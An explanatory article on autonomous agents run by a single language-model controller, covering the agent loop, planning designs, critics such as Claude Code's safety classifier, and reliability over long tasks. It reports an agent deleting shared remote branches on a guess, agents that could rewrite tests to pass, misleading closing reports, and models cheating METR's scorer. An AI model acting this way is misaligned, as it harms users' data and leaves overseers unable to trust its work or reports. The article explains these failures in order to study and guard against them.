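# Single language-model controllers in autonomous agents, and the critics added to check their decisions

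## What are a language-model controller and a critic?

An autonomous agent, in the sense common since about 2023, is a program that carries out a task over many actions with little human direction. It might fix a fault in a large codebase, or search the web for an answer and write it up. In one widespread design, a single language model, called the controller, plans the work, chooses each action, reads the result and decides when the task is done. Controllers make mistakes, and some of these delete data, so developers add components called critics, which inspect the controller's decisions and can stop or redirect them.

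### The model and the software around it

A language model reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps no memory between calls, so the only information it has is what training left in its weights and the text it reads for that call. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, says the bare model answers one prompt and stops.

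That text is the model's context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. In a coding agent, it holds the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the files the model has opened and the output of the commands so far. The context window is the limit on its size, and both the model's input and its output count toward that limit.

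A model opens a file or runs a command by writing a tool call, because it cannot do either itself. A tool call is a request in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software receives the request, runs the program and adds the output to the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives the example of a request to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and report the output.

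This ordinary software is called the harness. Anthropic uses the word for its coding agent, Claude Code, meaning the layer around the model that provides tools and manages what the model sees. The harness also enforces rules, such as which commands need permission. When the context nears its limit, the harness has the conversation summarized, and detailed instructions from early on can be lost. Some people use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that shape the model's behaviour. Claude Code's documentation uses "harness" more broadly, for everything except the model.

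### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recounts an incident in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control program Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command.

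If a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches, the harness first builds a context from its instructions, the list of available tools and the request. The model might then output a tool call that lists the branches. The harness runs the command and appends the list to the context, from which the model generates a command to pick out the old branches, and then one to delete them. Finally, the model outputs a message such as "I removed the old branches" with no tool call, so the harness ends the run and returns control to the programmer. Each pass through the loop is a step, and the full record of actions and results is the trajectory. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

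The agent's closing message can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. So when an agent stops, we know for certain only that the controller judged the work finished.

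Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in three equations. With the index for the individual agent left out, they are

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, and $h_0$ contains only the task. The decision function $\pi$, in practice the language model, maps the history to an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ appends the action and observation to the history, which is truncated if it no longer fits the context window. In the example, $h_0$ is "clean up old branches", $\alpha_0$ is the command that lists them, $o_0$ is the list, and $h_1$ contains all three.

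The notation simplifies slightly by making the observation depend on the action alone, whereas listing the branches gives a different result after the delete than before it. But the notation is exact in making the action depend only on the history, which matters most here. If $h_0$ doesn't specify whether remote branches count, and no later observation settles it, the controller has to either ask or guess, and in the incident it guessed.

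### Where the design came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the loop, in which the agent also chose each action from its past actions and observations. It added "thoughts" that the model writes between actions. These passages of reasoning change nothing in the outside world, but they join the context and so inform later choices. For questions about facts, the model could search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer, so the model itself decided when to finish. Using this method, Google's PaLM-540B was given one or two worked examples and no further training, and it beat imitation and reinforcement-learning methods by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site.

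The word "controller" was in use by the following spring. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read a user's request, break it into tasks, assign each task to a specialist model from Hugging Face's public collection and write up the results. This fits the loop above less closely, because ChatGPT listed all the tasks at once, whereas ReAct's model chose each action after seeing the last result. AutoGPT, an open-source program from the same spring, ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal that the user had typed in. In *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) charted papers from January 2021 to August 2023 and described the whole area as using language models as "central controllers".

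### What counts as a single controller

Kim and colleagues call a system single-agent when all its perception, planning and action happen in "a single sequential loop controlled by one LLM instance". Such an agent may use tools, reason in writing and reflect on its own work. A multi-agent system has several language-model agents that communicate through messages or shared memory.

The sensible reading of "instance" is one running history, with one model choosing actions from it. The word can't refer to the model's weights, because the main comparison in the same paper uses one model at a time in each arrangement, and a team of copies still counts as several agents. Classifying a system therefore means counting the histories from which a model chooses actions.

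When the harness appends an instruction to check the list of branches before deleting anything, the model writes a criticism of its own list. This criticism is added to the same history, so there is still one controller. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that self-reflection doesn't amount to collaboration between agents. The case is less clear when the harness sends the list to the same model in a fresh context, without the history. The reviewing copy has its own context but only returns comments, and every action still comes from the original loop, so under the counting rule this is one controller with a separate critic.

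A model that calls a second model as a tool is often just as easy to classify. When HuggingGPT's controller passes a photograph to an object-detection model and gets back a list of objects, the detector is part of the environment, much like a search engine. The advisor feature in Claude Code is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* describes a main model that can consult another, typically stronger model, which receives the entire conversation, including every tool call and result. According to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the advisor sends back a plan, a correction or a stop signal, and never calls tools itself.

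Some of the planning therefore happens outside the main model. The system still seems to have a single controller under Kim and colleagues' formal definition, although a strict reading of the "all perception, planning and action" clause could exclude it. The definition requires an agent to have a set of tool calls to choose from and a function that chooses among them, and the advisor has neither. The main model decides when to consult the advisor, and Anthropic reports that the main model generally follows the advice but adapts when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim.

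A system that uses subagents has at least two controllers. In Claude Code, the main model can start a subagent to handle part of the work. Anthropic describes subagents as separate agent instances. Each runs in its own conversation, where its intermediate tool calls stay, and only its final message returns. Anthropic also notes that the delegation appears in the transcript as a tool call. In the main model's history, a subagent is therefore indistinguishable from a tool, with one instruction going out and one report coming back. But the subagent runs a second loop that chooses actions from its own history, and it may start subagents of its own. A "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the conversation so far, is also a separate controller, because the two histories diverge from the next action onward.

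The boundary matters in practice because work passes between the two histories by message, in a handoff, and anything the message omits is lost. Suppose the main controller reads "clean up old branches" and tells a subagent to "delete the stale remote branches". The subagent's history starts with that instruction, where a user's request would normally be, and doesn't include the programmer's vaguer wording. Anthropic gives this as the reason for checking such instructions when the controller delegates them, while they are still recognisable as the agent's choice and not the user's. Because delegation can vary from job to job, "single-controller" describes a run better than a product. Claude Code, for example, is a single-controller agent on a job where the model delegates nothing, but a multi-agent system on one where it starts subagents.

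### What makes something a critic

In the three equations, the controller produces $\alpha_t$ and the environment carries it out, with no check on whether the action is a good idea. A critic is any component that evaluates the controller's plan, action or result and can change what happens next.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, the critic is a classifier, a second language model instructed to sort actions into safe and dangerous. Before a shell command runs, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block the command. A blocked command never reaches the environment. The controller receives a refusal and a reason instead of the result, so $o_t$ is the refusal rather than $E(\alpha_t)$, and the controller picks its next action with that refusal in its history. Anthropic lists the branch deletion among the actions that this classifier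 is meant to block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have had only local branches in mind.

The definition also requires that a critic be able to change what happens next. Developers routinely use test suites, or models that score the transcript, to grade agents after a run has finished. These graders aren't acting as critics, because their grades can't affect that run. The same test suite does act as a critic if the harness runs it halfway through the job and feeds the failures back to the controller.

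A critic checks the controller's decisions but leaves the choice of the next action to the controller. After the classifier blocks the delete, for example, the controller still has to choose between listing the local branches and asking the programmer what "old" means. One model can fill both roles in turn, as it does when it reviews its own plan. The advisor is also a critic whenever it sends a correction or a stop signal.

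Some critics are program checks, which are tests, rules or validators that don't use a model. Claude Code applies fixed rules before its classifier runs. Tools that can't modify state, such as file reads, pass automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, while most shell commands go on to the classifier. A rule refusing every remote deletion would have prevented the branch incident, but it would also have blocked a programmer who asked for that deletion, because such a rule checks only the command and not the conversation. The classifier does take the conversation into account, but can misinterpret it. Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff in grading agents. Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form, while model graders can handle open-ended work but cost more and don't always give the same verdict twice.

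Either kind of critic can make a mistake by allowing the remote deletion (a miss) or by blocking the removal of local branches that the programmer wanted to delete (a false alarm).

A human approver sits at the same point in the loop as the classifier. Claude Code originally asked its user before running commands or changing files, but Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the classifier's review had become the default by August 2026. A critic that allows or blocks actions in a person's place is an approval reviewer. The person differs from it in more than accuracy, because the programmer knows what "old branches" meant and can also grant permission on the spot for something the original request didn't cover. An approval reviewer has to work out from the messages it can read whether the programmer ever gave that permission.

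## How does one model plan and direct a task of many steps?

A critic can check only decisions the controller has already made, and a long task involves many of them, from how to interpret the request to whether to ask the user a question. Agent designs differ mainly in when the controller plans. It can plan before each action, write one full plan at the start, or write a plan and revise it along the way.

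### From the request to a tool call

In Codex, the first prompt ends with the user's request. According to Bolin, the text before it includes the name of the current folder and a list of folders the agent may write to. The model writes a tool call's inputs, or arguments, in JSON, a text format for labelled data. The shell tool's arguments include a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Another built-in tool, `update_plan`, takes a plan and an explanation. The controller can use it to record how it has split up the task, and Codex adds this call to the history like any other.

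Plans most often go wrong in the choice of tool or its arguments, at least in *DisasterBench* (2026), a test of plans for disaster-response tasks. Across 14 models and five planning methods, the first error in a faulty plan was a wrong tool in 48.8% of cases and a wrong argument in 35.8%. The rest were errors in the plan's structure. Having more tools available can make the choice harder. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) examined 20 questions that their agent answered correctly with two tools but wrongly with seven. In 17 of them, the agent had misused a tool, for instance by searching for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses.

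The controller also decides whether to involve the user. In Codex, the message that ends the loop can be a question instead of an answer. Claude Code gives the model a tool for asking questions. In both systems, the controller must detect an ambiguity to ask about it.

### Planning one step at a time

In ReAct, an early agent loop, the model plans by writing "thoughts" between its actions rather than in a separate stage. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all possible texts. The model can use a thought to split the goal into parts, record which are finished, or change course after an unexpected result.

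Deleting the thoughts from the worked examples in the ReAct prompt lowered performance. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded on 71% of games, against 45% for the best without. Based on its own experiments, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to mixing thoughts with actions. That objection matters less for recent models that don't depend on such examples to learn to mix the two. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), for example, describes a model designed to alternate between reasoning and tool calls and to carry its reasoning forward from one step to the next.

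ReAct needs about one model call per action, and each call rereads everything so far. Suppose the instructions, examples and question come to $F$ tokens, and each round of thought, action and observation adds $m$. Over $k$ calls, the formula that Xu and colleagues derive for the input simplifies to

$$kF + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,m.$$

With $F = 1{,}000$ and $m = 200$, five calls process a total of 7,000 tokens and fifty calls process 295,000. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends also grows quadratically. Caching reduces the computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work as long as the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. With cache hits, the model's computation grows only linearly.

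The controller sees any unexpected result before it chooses its next action, but it doesn't always respond well. Yao and colleagues read 50 ReAct runs that had ended in wrong answers and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, searches returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover. Xu and colleagues saw a similar loop, in which the agent alternated between two failing tools until it ran out of context.

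### Writing the whole plan first

HuggingGPT, the 2023 system in which ChatGPT directed specialist models, plans everything before it acts. Shen and colleagues divide its work into four stages:

1. In task planning, ChatGPT turns the request into a list of tasks. Each entry has a type, a number, its inputs and the numbers of the tasks it depends on. If a user wants a new picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as a person in a photograph, task 0 detects the pose and task 1 generates the picture. The input of task 1 contains a placeholder for the output of task 0.
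2. In model selection, the harness finds models of the right type on Hugging Face and keeps those with the most downloads. ChatGPT picks one from their descriptions.
3. In task execution, the harness runs the chosen models, replaces placeholders with real outputs and runs independent tasks in parallel.
4. In response generation, ChatGPT reads the plan, the chosen models and their results, and writes the answer.

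This design uses one call to plan, one per task to select a model and one to answer. No stage revises the plan, so an error in it affects every later stage. Planning errors were common in 2023. Human experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests, and GPT-4's plans were correct for 41% of the requests that needed a sequence of tasks and 58% of those with branching dependencies. Human judges found that the system resolved 63% of 130 requests when GPT-3.5 was the controller.

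ReWOO applies the same idea to ordinary tools and needs only two model calls. A Planner writes every tool call in advance, again with placeholders. Workers run the tools, and a Solver reads the plans and the evidence and writes the answer. In the notation above, ReWOO's total input is at most about $2F + km$, or 12,000 tokens for fifty actions instead of 295,000. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReWOO with GPT-3.5 used an average of 1,986 tokens, compared with 9,795 for ReAct. It was also slightly more accurate, at 42.4% compared with 40.8%.

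Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%. They describe ReWOO as relatively robust, but I don't think this result shows that it handles surprises well. Its Planner never received the failure messages, and since the tools returned no evidence, the remaining correct answers presumably came from what the model already knew.

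ReWOO's plans fail when they depend on a wrong expectation. In one case, the Planner scheduled a step to extract a person's age from the result of a Wikipedia search, but the page didn't contain the age. For some tasks, advance planning doesn't work at all. In one ALFWorld game, the player has to "put some vase in safe" in a room with dozens of drawers, shelves and cabinets. A planner that can't search them has to list every place the vase might be.

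Token savings also depend on how the plan is executed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports about 1,500 tokens for a plan written in one go, and 15,500 to 40,200 for a ReAct run, depending on the model. Most of that gap disappears if the executor runs a loop of its own. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 99,000 tokens per task, and variants that planned first used 96,000 to 124,000. Those variants also called a model that predicts the results of actions, so planning doesn't account for the whole difference. *Prefix Executability* (2026) has a cleaner comparison on airline and retail tasks, where the figures for GPT-5.4 imply that adding a plan to ReAct increases token use by about 11% and waiting time by about 20%.

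### Planning again after a surprise

In a mixed design, the agent writes a plan and updates it during the run. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a Planner to write the high-level steps and an Executor to turn them into clicks and typing on web pages. If the request is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan can't include the contributor's name. After the Executor opens the contributors page, the Planner writes a new plan with the name in it.

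Erdogan and colleagues tested their trained Executor on the 165 web tasks of WebArena-Lite. It succeeded 37.0% of the time with no Planner, 43.6% with a fixed plan and 53.9% with a new plan after every action. The last figure reflects extra training on examples of replanning as well as the replanning itself. An untrained Planner lowered the same Executor's success rate to 23.6%, so its plans were worse than none. Replanning after every action takes roughly two model calls per action, which they acknowledge is slow.

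How often to replan is disputed. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, model the cost of a new plan as

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}},$$

where the last term stands for the harm from changing course too often. A new plan is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds this sum. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to plan at various fixed intervals in a survival game and a graph-search task, and intermediate intervals beat both constant planning and none. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked the most.

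*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite on a grid-world task, where updating the plan every five steps instead of every step cut the success rate by 14.96%. But its model had been trained with a new plan at every step, not at longer intervals. The two results are compatible if the best interval depends on the training as well as the task.

The agent also needs a way to decide when to make a new plan. Paglieri and colleagues trained a small model to decide this for itself, after finding that telling a model without this training to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) instead uses code in the harness to score how much the scene has changed since the last plan and request a new one when the score passes a threshold.

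A third option is to let the executor report problems, but it may not recognise them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had a planner and an executor each describe the same scene in a puzzle or grid world. In 85% of failed runs, the two descriptions contradicted each other at least once. When the planner set an impossible sub-goal, GPT-5.6-sol as the executor returned it to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When it was given the relevant facts about the scene, it did so in 94.5%.

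| Design | Model calls for $k$ actions | What happens after a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (ReAct) | About $k$ | The controller sees it before the next action, but may repeat itself |
| Full plan first (ReWOO) | 2, plus any tools that are models | The remaining tool calls go ahead as written |
| New plan after every action (Plan-and-Act) | About $2k$ | The next plan takes it into account |
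| New plan when a sub-goal ends or fails | About $k$, plus one per plan | The plan changes only if something detects the problem |

A separate planning call may become less useful as models improve. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested GPT-6-generation models on robot manipulation and found that a separate call to split the task into subtasks took longer and brought no improvement. This result covers only one kind of task, but it suggests that a strong controller can do this planning within the loop.

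### When the history outgrows the context

When a conversation nears the context limit, the harness shortens it, which is called compaction. Early versions of Codex had the model write a summary. Bolin explains that the current version uses a dedicated service, whose output includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. Programmers can't read this item to check for omissions, as they could with the written summary.

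Notes in files survive compaction because they are stored outside the conversation. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file the harness loads in every session. The model also saves its own notes, such as the user's preferences, and each new session begins with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first.

Retrieval keeps material out of the context until the controller needs it. Claude Code at first shows the model only the names of tools from external services, and loads their full definitions on demand. It also shows a short description of each skill, which is a packaged set of instructions, and loads the full text when the skill is used. The controller can also reread a project file instead of relying on memory. Subagents save space too, because they return only summaries to the controller.

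Sometimes the simplest remedy is to delete old results. The Executor in *Plan-and-Act* discards redundant page code before each new action, and the plan is updated to keep the important information. *Embo-Harness* found that removing past observations saved time and left performance about the same. Deletion is less risky for a robot, which can look at the scene again, than for a coding agent, which can't recover a user's lost instruction by looking at the code.

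Claude Code combines most of these methods around a step-by-step loop. Anthropic describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model uses the results of each step to decide what the next one requires. Users can switch to plan mode, in which the model explores the project and proposes a plan without editing source files. They can also type a correction during a run, and the model reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish.

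### A worked trace

Anthropic's documentation illustrates the loop with the request "fix the failing tests". The invented run below applies the same request to an online shop's code. The harness allows every action inside the project folder, so the only checks are the project's 40 tests and the user's reply.

| Step | Controller's action | Result | Unchecked decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | Two fail, because they expect an invoice to fall due one day later than the code calculates | "Fix" means changing the code and leaving the tests alone |
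| 2 | Plans to correct the day count and opens `billing.py` | The code adds 30 days to the order date | The day count is at fault |
| 3 | Changes 30 to 31 and reruns the tests | The two tests pass, but five others fail | None: the tests expose the bad edit |
| 4 | Abandons the plan, restores the 30 and searches for the source of the order date | `orders.py` uses the date in UTC, but the shop's settings specify Tokyo time | The time zone explains the original failures |
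| 5 | Asks whether due dates should follow Tokyo time | The user says yes | This is the only question worth asking |
| 6 | Changes `orders.py` to record order dates in Tokyo time | The harness saves the edit | The order date itself should change, and not just the due date |
| 7 | Reruns the tests | All 40 pass | These tests cover everything the edit affects |
| 8 | Reports that the tests pass and due dates follow Tokyo time | The harness ends the run | The task is finished and the report is complete |

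The revised plan works because Tokyo is nine hours ahead of UTC. An order placed there before nine in the morning has the previous day's date in UTC, and both failing tests use such orders. The tests at step 7 therefore support the diagnosis the controller made at step 4, which no component had checked at the time.

The tests couldn't have caught a different reading of the request at step 1. If the controller had taken "fix the failing tests" as permission to rewrite the tests, it could have changed the two expected dates in them, and all 40 would have passed with the fault still in place.

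The edit at step 6 could also change the shop's sales figures. Suppose the daily sales report groups orders by the same date, and no test covers the report. Orders placed before nine would then move to a different day. The user agreed to a change in due dates, but the controller never mentioned the report.

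## Why does one controller become less reliable as the task gets longer?

In the billing example, seven of the controller's eight steps contained an unchecked decision, yet the run ended well. Such luck is less likely over the hundreds of tool calls a Codex request can involve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

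### The arithmetic of many steps

If every step must succeed, and each does so with probability $p$, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same relation for length. If $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the success rate has dropped to $s$, then $p^{H_s} = s$, which gives

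$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success drops to 80% | Steps until success drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

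The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents do repair some mistakes, which improves their chance of success. In the billing example, the controller undid its bad edit after the tests exposed it. If an agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the rate of fatal errors per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

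Steps late in a run tend to go wrong more often than early ones, so assuming that every step is equally risky usually understates the risk of the later steps.

### Accuracy falls as the context fills

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured the rise in errors by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep a ledger. At each step the model received one transaction and reported the new balance. Memo text brought each transaction to about 400 tokens. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one and identified it only by a reference number, so the model had to look back for the amount. Anchan and Sen marked a step as correct if the balance changed by the right amount, even if the previous balance was wrong.

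| Tokens in the context | Steps that failed |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% |

The effect on whole tasks is clearer without percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. The other steps failed 2.1% of the time in the shortest contexts. If that rate had held throughout, the formula would predict a clean run on 68% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 38% of those with 50 and 15% of those with 100. The actual figures were 50%, 6% and 0%.

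Some of the rise in failures comes from the test's limit of 512 output tokens per step. The model reasoned at greater length as the context grew, and sometimes hit the limit. But even excluding those calls, 60% of the non-fee steps in the longest contexts failed.

The ledger test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer history also contains more entries to search and more of the model's own mistakes. Anchan and Sen isolated it in a simpler test. They gave the same model arithmetic problems, each in a fresh context after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. An instruction at the top of the context required a final line in a set format. The model got between 3.5% and 6% of the numbers wrong at every length, but the share of replies without the required line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 replies). In 47 of those 51, the number was still right.

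So the model could still do the sum but had lost track of an instruction. That matters for agents because a user's restrictions usually come at the start. If the programmer in the branch example had begun with "leave the remote branches alone", the controller might still write a working command to delete them fifty commands later. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating an instruction near the point where the model needs it would help, though they didn't test this.

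It is less clear how far these numbers apply to stronger models. Anchan and Sen cite tests of older models by Modarressi and colleagues, in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 to 69.7. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate after 100 steps, provided the history contained no errors. But their task was much easier than the ledger because it only required looking up a number and adding it.

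### Errors in the history lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed that task so that the model didn't have to plan or recall anything from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. At each step the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet within 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps for the share of mistake-free runs to fall below half.

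Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, any loss of accuracy by step 100 had to come from length. When more of them were wrong, accuracy fell further in a history of the same length. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a string of mistakes is likely to be followed by another. Larger models lost less accuracy because of length, but not because of earlier errors.

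An earlier error can also cause later ones even when the model reasons correctly. Anchan and Sen ran a version of the ledger task that started a fresh conversation every five transactions to keep the context short. The model still got 7% of percentage fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% wrong after the fiftieth. It was mostly computing the correct percentage of an incorrect balance. Of these later fees, it got only 3 of 55 wrong when the preceding balance was right, compared with 283 of 340 when that balance was wrong.

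Both effects begin only after the first error, so they make recovery harder but don't change the chance of a flawless run. An agent that can undo a bad edit doesn't need a flawless run, but it must reason well when its history contains a recent mistake and perhaps a wrong explanation of it.

Models trained to reason before answering may largely avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at step 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, or that the models may be less exposed to their history because the set-up removed their reasoning from earlier steps. If removing the old reasoning is what helped, agents such as MiniMax-M2, which carry their reasoning forward from step to step, don't get that benefit.

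Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues used other researchers' notes on failed agent runs to estimate how often an agent kept repeating or building on a mistake. They estimated that this happened in 48% of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33% in a simulated shop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on such tasks, and a repeated mistake could also mean that the model never had the right idea.

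Shortening the history can help. Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, stayed accurate for longer when the harness gave it only its most recent steps, and smaller windows worked better. But the task was to keep a running total, which depends only on the previous total and the next number. On the ledger, a very short window would hide the amounts that later transactions refer to, and in the branch example it would soon hide the user's request.

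### The controller writes its own report

At the end of a run, the user may read only the controller's closing message. The longer the run, the more the controller has to leave out of this message, and the same model that made the decisions chooses what to omit.

The message can mislead by leaving something out or claiming too much. The billing agent wrote an accurate closing message but didn't warn that the edit might also change the sales report. If it had written that every date in the shop now followed Tokyo time, its user would have had no reason to look for other places that still used UTC.

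Neither example depends on the length of the run, but an inaccurate report is harder to notice in a longer run. A programmer can compare the billing agent's summary with its eight steps in a couple of minutes, but few people would check a summary against several hundred tool calls.

A controller sometimes describes a task instead of doing it. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to control two physical robots. Occasionally o3 explained how to carry out a feasible task and then stopped without moving anything. They added a second model that reads the log and can prompt the controller to continue. They also had every robot action return a short status message with the cause of any failure, because without that message the controller might invent a plausible but wrong cause.

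An inaccurate account can also do harm before the run ends. After compaction, later steps may have only the model's own summary to work from. If the summary omits that a needed file was missing, the controller may continue as if the file had been there, and the history will no longer contain the evidence needed to correct the mistake.

### How long a task can one controller finish?

The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to do it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

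*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, meaning that it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 25 minutes. Agents typically take a fraction of the human time on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project, who would be slower than someone who already knew the code.

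The gap between GPT-5's two horizons is larger than the compounding formula predicts. If each minute of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the measured figure is 25. METR's results for individual tasks suggest this is because tasks of similar length have very different success rates, whereas the formula gives them about the same one. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Success depends heavily on whether a task contains something the model can't do, and even a short task can contain one. Running the agent again won't help much with such tasks.

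The task suite METR used for these measurements now has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In January, METR (2026) warned that it had relatively few tasks these models couldn't do. Claude Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, but The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The choice of statistical method also matters more for longer horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

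For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest uncertainty was what to count as success. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model's estimated 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which in these tests generally means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure to over 270 hours if it counts as success. An agent's measured performance on long tasks can therefore depend as much on how its work is checked as on the work itself.

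*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, reports new measurements from a suite with much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with the length of feasible tasks doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still the same fraction of it as for GPT-5, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours. This rough extrapolation gives a sense of how much shorter tasks have to be when failure has serious consequences.

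### Open-ended work

Most of METR's original tasks are software problems with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score.

The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

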